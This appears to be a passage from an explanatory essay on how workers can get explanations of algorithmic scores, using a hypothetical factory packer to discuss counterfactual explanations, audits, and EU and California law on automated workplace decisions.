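The software reports the smallest change: with 26 months of service instead of 14, she would have scored 65. This is true of the model, and anyone with access can check it by replay. As advice it is useless, since all she can do is wait a year. (It does tell her that the tool marks down newer staff, which she may want to object to.)

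The next smallest change is 30 fewer minutes of stoppage on her machine. She can't act on this either, because the machine jams as a result of the factory postponing its maintenance. Telling her in a letter that she would have kept her bonus with less stoppage also suggests that she caused it.

The vendor can tell the software to change only things she controls, which leaves the number of cartons she packs. So she packs 58 an hour the next month. The replay had kept her other numbers the same, but the old machine jams more often at that speed, and her stoppages rise to 105 minutes. With the rest of her record much the same, she scores 63 and loses the bonus again.

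Looking for the smallest change can also draw attention away from a mistake. Suppose both late arrivals are wrong and 15 of the 90 minutes belong to someone else's shift. Correcting the late arrivals brings her to 63, and correcting the minutes as well brings her to 65, so she should have received the bonus. The formula gives this pair of corrections a size of 2.5, which is larger than any change in the table that reaches 65. The search has no information about which changes would make her record accurate.

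The manager should therefore give her the record first and ask whether it is right. He can then show her several replays instead of one, tell her which items she controls, and warn her that the results will no longer apply if the vendor retrains the model.

### Understanding the workplace as well as the score

In *Freedom at Work*, the philosopher Vredenburgh argues that workers need explanations of their workplace even when they have nothing to appeal against. She imagines a society that has become perfectly just by handing its decisions to an algorithm too complex for anyone to understand. An oracle that everyone rightly trusts has told the citizens that it is just. Vredenburgh expects many readers to feel that something is still wrong.

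Vredenburgh begins with the fact that people can't avoid taking some attitude to the institutions that shape their lives, whether they endorse them, oppose them or just go along. She calls this attitude a *practical orientation*, and thinks it should fit what the institution is really like and rest on reasons the person can grasp. Work fills a large part of most lives, but workers often can't tell from their own stations whether the whole place treats people well, because the relevant knowledge is spread across the organisation. They need somebody to explain how it works and what its rules are for. Vredenburgh sees this understanding as part of being free at work, and therefore valuable even if it never helps anyone win an appeal.

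Explaining a decision also affects how people do their jobs, because job descriptions leave some things to their judgment. The packer has a reason to report every jam if she knows that the factory uses the scores to decide which machines and people need help, but if she knows it uses them to choose whom to dismiss, she has a reason to keep quiet and look for another job.

Vredenburgh then argues that technical opacity isn't the greatest threat to this kind of understanding. Often it is enough to know what a system is for. If nobody should stay in jail for lack of bail money, a defendant can see what is wrong without learning why an algorithm set bail at a particular sum. In other cases people need to know a rule but not the code behind it. When Indiana automated its welfare system, the number of denied applications doubled to over a million in three years. The system labelled any error in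 an applicant's paperwork "failure to cooperate", which led to an automatic loss of benefits within a month. Knowing that rule helps people see that the system was policing the poor.

She thinks isolation and managerial control do more damage. One of her examples is Ayesha, a worker in Hyderabad who compares photographs for a company such as Uber. The software has flagged a driver because he shaved off his beard, and Ayesha judges whether both pictures show the same man. People who do small tasks like this often don't know what larger project their work is part of, and the platforms generally give them no way to talk to each other. Uber controlled its drivers by making them accept a ride before they could see its destination or fare. Automated prompts like these also leave workers without a manager they could ask for a reason.

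Vredenburgh's argument is persuasive about purposes. The tablet factory's managers know why they bought the tool, and if the packer doesn't, it's because nobody told her. The argument is weaker where workers need to know the rule itself. People could find Indiana's rule because people had written it, but the makers of a trained model can't state its rule. If the scoring model had learned to mark down anyone who takes sick leave, the managers could describe its purpose sincerely and still be wrong about what it does. Vredenburgh also accepts that if a job serves a bad purpose, a full explanation won't give the worker a reason to identify with the job.

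### Do individual explanations protect anyone?

One could object that individual explanations give the most work to the person with the least time and the most to lose. The packer has to request the explanation, understand it and challenge her employer. If she wins, she gets €150 back, but the tool keeps scoring everyone else the same way.

A packer also sees only her own case. Suppose 100 packers work on the old line and 100 on a new one, and the tool marks down 30 on the old line and 6 on the new. Each of the 30 could receive an accurate letter saying that her machine had stopped for too long, but she couldn't tell from it that most of the low scores came from the old line.

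Arora and Calegari distinguish code audits, which examine the program and its parameters, from outcome audits, which compare results for different groups, and process audits, which look at governance, documentation and design decisions. Few companies allow code audits, but an outcome audit needs only records of who got what, so it works equally well on opaque and readable models. Arora and Calegari give the example of Twitter's photo-cropping tool, which Twitter retired after researchers found in 2021 that it consistently favoured white faces in previews.

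After an audit, a union could negotiate to remove machine stoppages from the score. That would also help the next packer, who wouldn't need to understand the model.

This is a strong argument for audits and bargaining but a weaker one for dropping explanations. An audit of averages wouldn't show that the badge reader failed on two mornings, and a tool that treats every group alike can still be wrong about one person. Companies can also weaken an audit by publishing only high-level summaries. Bargaining requires a union that knows what to bargain about. If the 30 packers compared their letters, they could discover the problem with the old line themselves. Vredenburgh argues that workers who understand how a structure affects them can see that they share a position, which can be a basis for collective action. Arora and Calegari want both kinds of protection, including clear reasons for any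 dismissal, demotion or pay cut, which the worker can then challenge.

Rystrøm and colleagues note that administrative law in most democratic systems requires public authorities to give reasons for consequential decisions, so a benefits office can't substitute a good audit for those reasons. The reasons have to be specific enough for the person affected to respond to them. An applicant whose letter gives only "failure to cooperate" as the reason can't tell whether she forgot a signature or a bank statement.

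### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a firm bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A firm may make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

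In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase means. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The firm told her it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, contradicting the refusal. When an Austrian court ordered the firm to explain itself, the firm added nothing, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the order decided that the firm had said enough.

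An expert for the next Austrian court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The firm must make clear which of the person's data it used, however complex the calculation is.

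The Court added that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find it enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The packer's case shows how little information such a counterfactual explanation can contain. A firm could send the packer the sentence about 26 months of service and claim to have complied. She could fairly object that the sentence leaves out her late arrivals and stoppages, so it doesn't help her give her view and contest the decision, which the ruling says is the main purpose of the right.

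The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets to withhold an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet had relied on them, and Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise one. The Court rejected that blanket rule. A firm that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the person's. The vendor of the scoring tool might therefore be allowed to keep some details from the packer, but the authority or court would decide.

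She may have trouble with the word "solely", because a manager signs every score. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court in the 2023 SCHUFA case treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract. The same reasoning could cover a manager who adopts the tool's score nearly every time. If he does weigh other evidence, she may lose this right to an explanation of the logic, but she can still ask for the data about her.

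### Two newer EU laws

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act addresses that gap by covering decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that evaluate workers' performance and tools that help authorities decide who gets public benefits. Someone who is seriously affected by such a decision, and believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not give them a right to have the decision reversed.

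It is less clear when she can use it. Under the original timetable, Article 86 applied from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same classification, so an employer might argue that Article 86 doesn't apply yet either. The factory would be unwise to rely on that argument, since it would have to prepare the explanation within about a year anyway.

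The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps, including the self-employed. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A platform must explain decisions that its automated systems make or support, and provide a contact person who can discuss them. It must give written reasons if it suspends an account or refuses to pay for work. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. A worker who asks for a review must get a reply within two weeks.

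The directive also requires platforms to tell workers' representatives the main factors in these systems and their relative importance, and to involve them in evaluating the effects of automated decisions at least every two years. It therefore combines individual explanations with the collective checks that the critics prefer. It doesn't cover the packer, because a tablet factory isn't a platform.

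### California's rule on dismissal and discipline

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies *primarily* on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

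The employer must also send the employee a separate notice in plain language. It has to say that an automated system was the main basis for the decision, that a person reviewed it, and whom she can contact. She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data.

If the packer worked in California, this would probably help her with the written warning. Losing a bonus might not count as discipline, a term the Act doesn't define. She could find out that the tool had recorded two late arrivals, but the Act doesn't entitle her to the rule, the main factors or a counterfactual. It also doesn't require the contact person to have the power to change anything.

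Another weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate the score using the same data that produced it. A manager could confirm from the log that the machine had stopped for 90 minutes and approve the warning without asking why it had stopped. He would then lack the independent evidence a reviewer needs.

Employers may also say that they relied primarily on something other than the automated system. But in enforcement proceedings under the Act, once it is clear that an employer used such a system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation.

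Lawmakers narrowed the Act before it passed. Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that Newsom vetoed a predecessor in October 2025, calling its rules overly broad. That bill would also have covered hiring, promotions, job assignments and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the new bill would have given workers a copy of the last 12 months of their data and, at one stage, let them sue for damages. The final Act gives them a description of the data instead, though a copy could show the packer the exact times of her supposed late arrivals. The Act leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

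The Act, which the state's union federation sponsored, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, leaves room for collective bargaining. A union and an employer can explicitly opt out of it if their agreement sets pay and working conditions and protects employees from algorithmic management. The packer's union could use such an agreement to stop the factory from counting machine stoppages against her, which none of these laws would require on its own.
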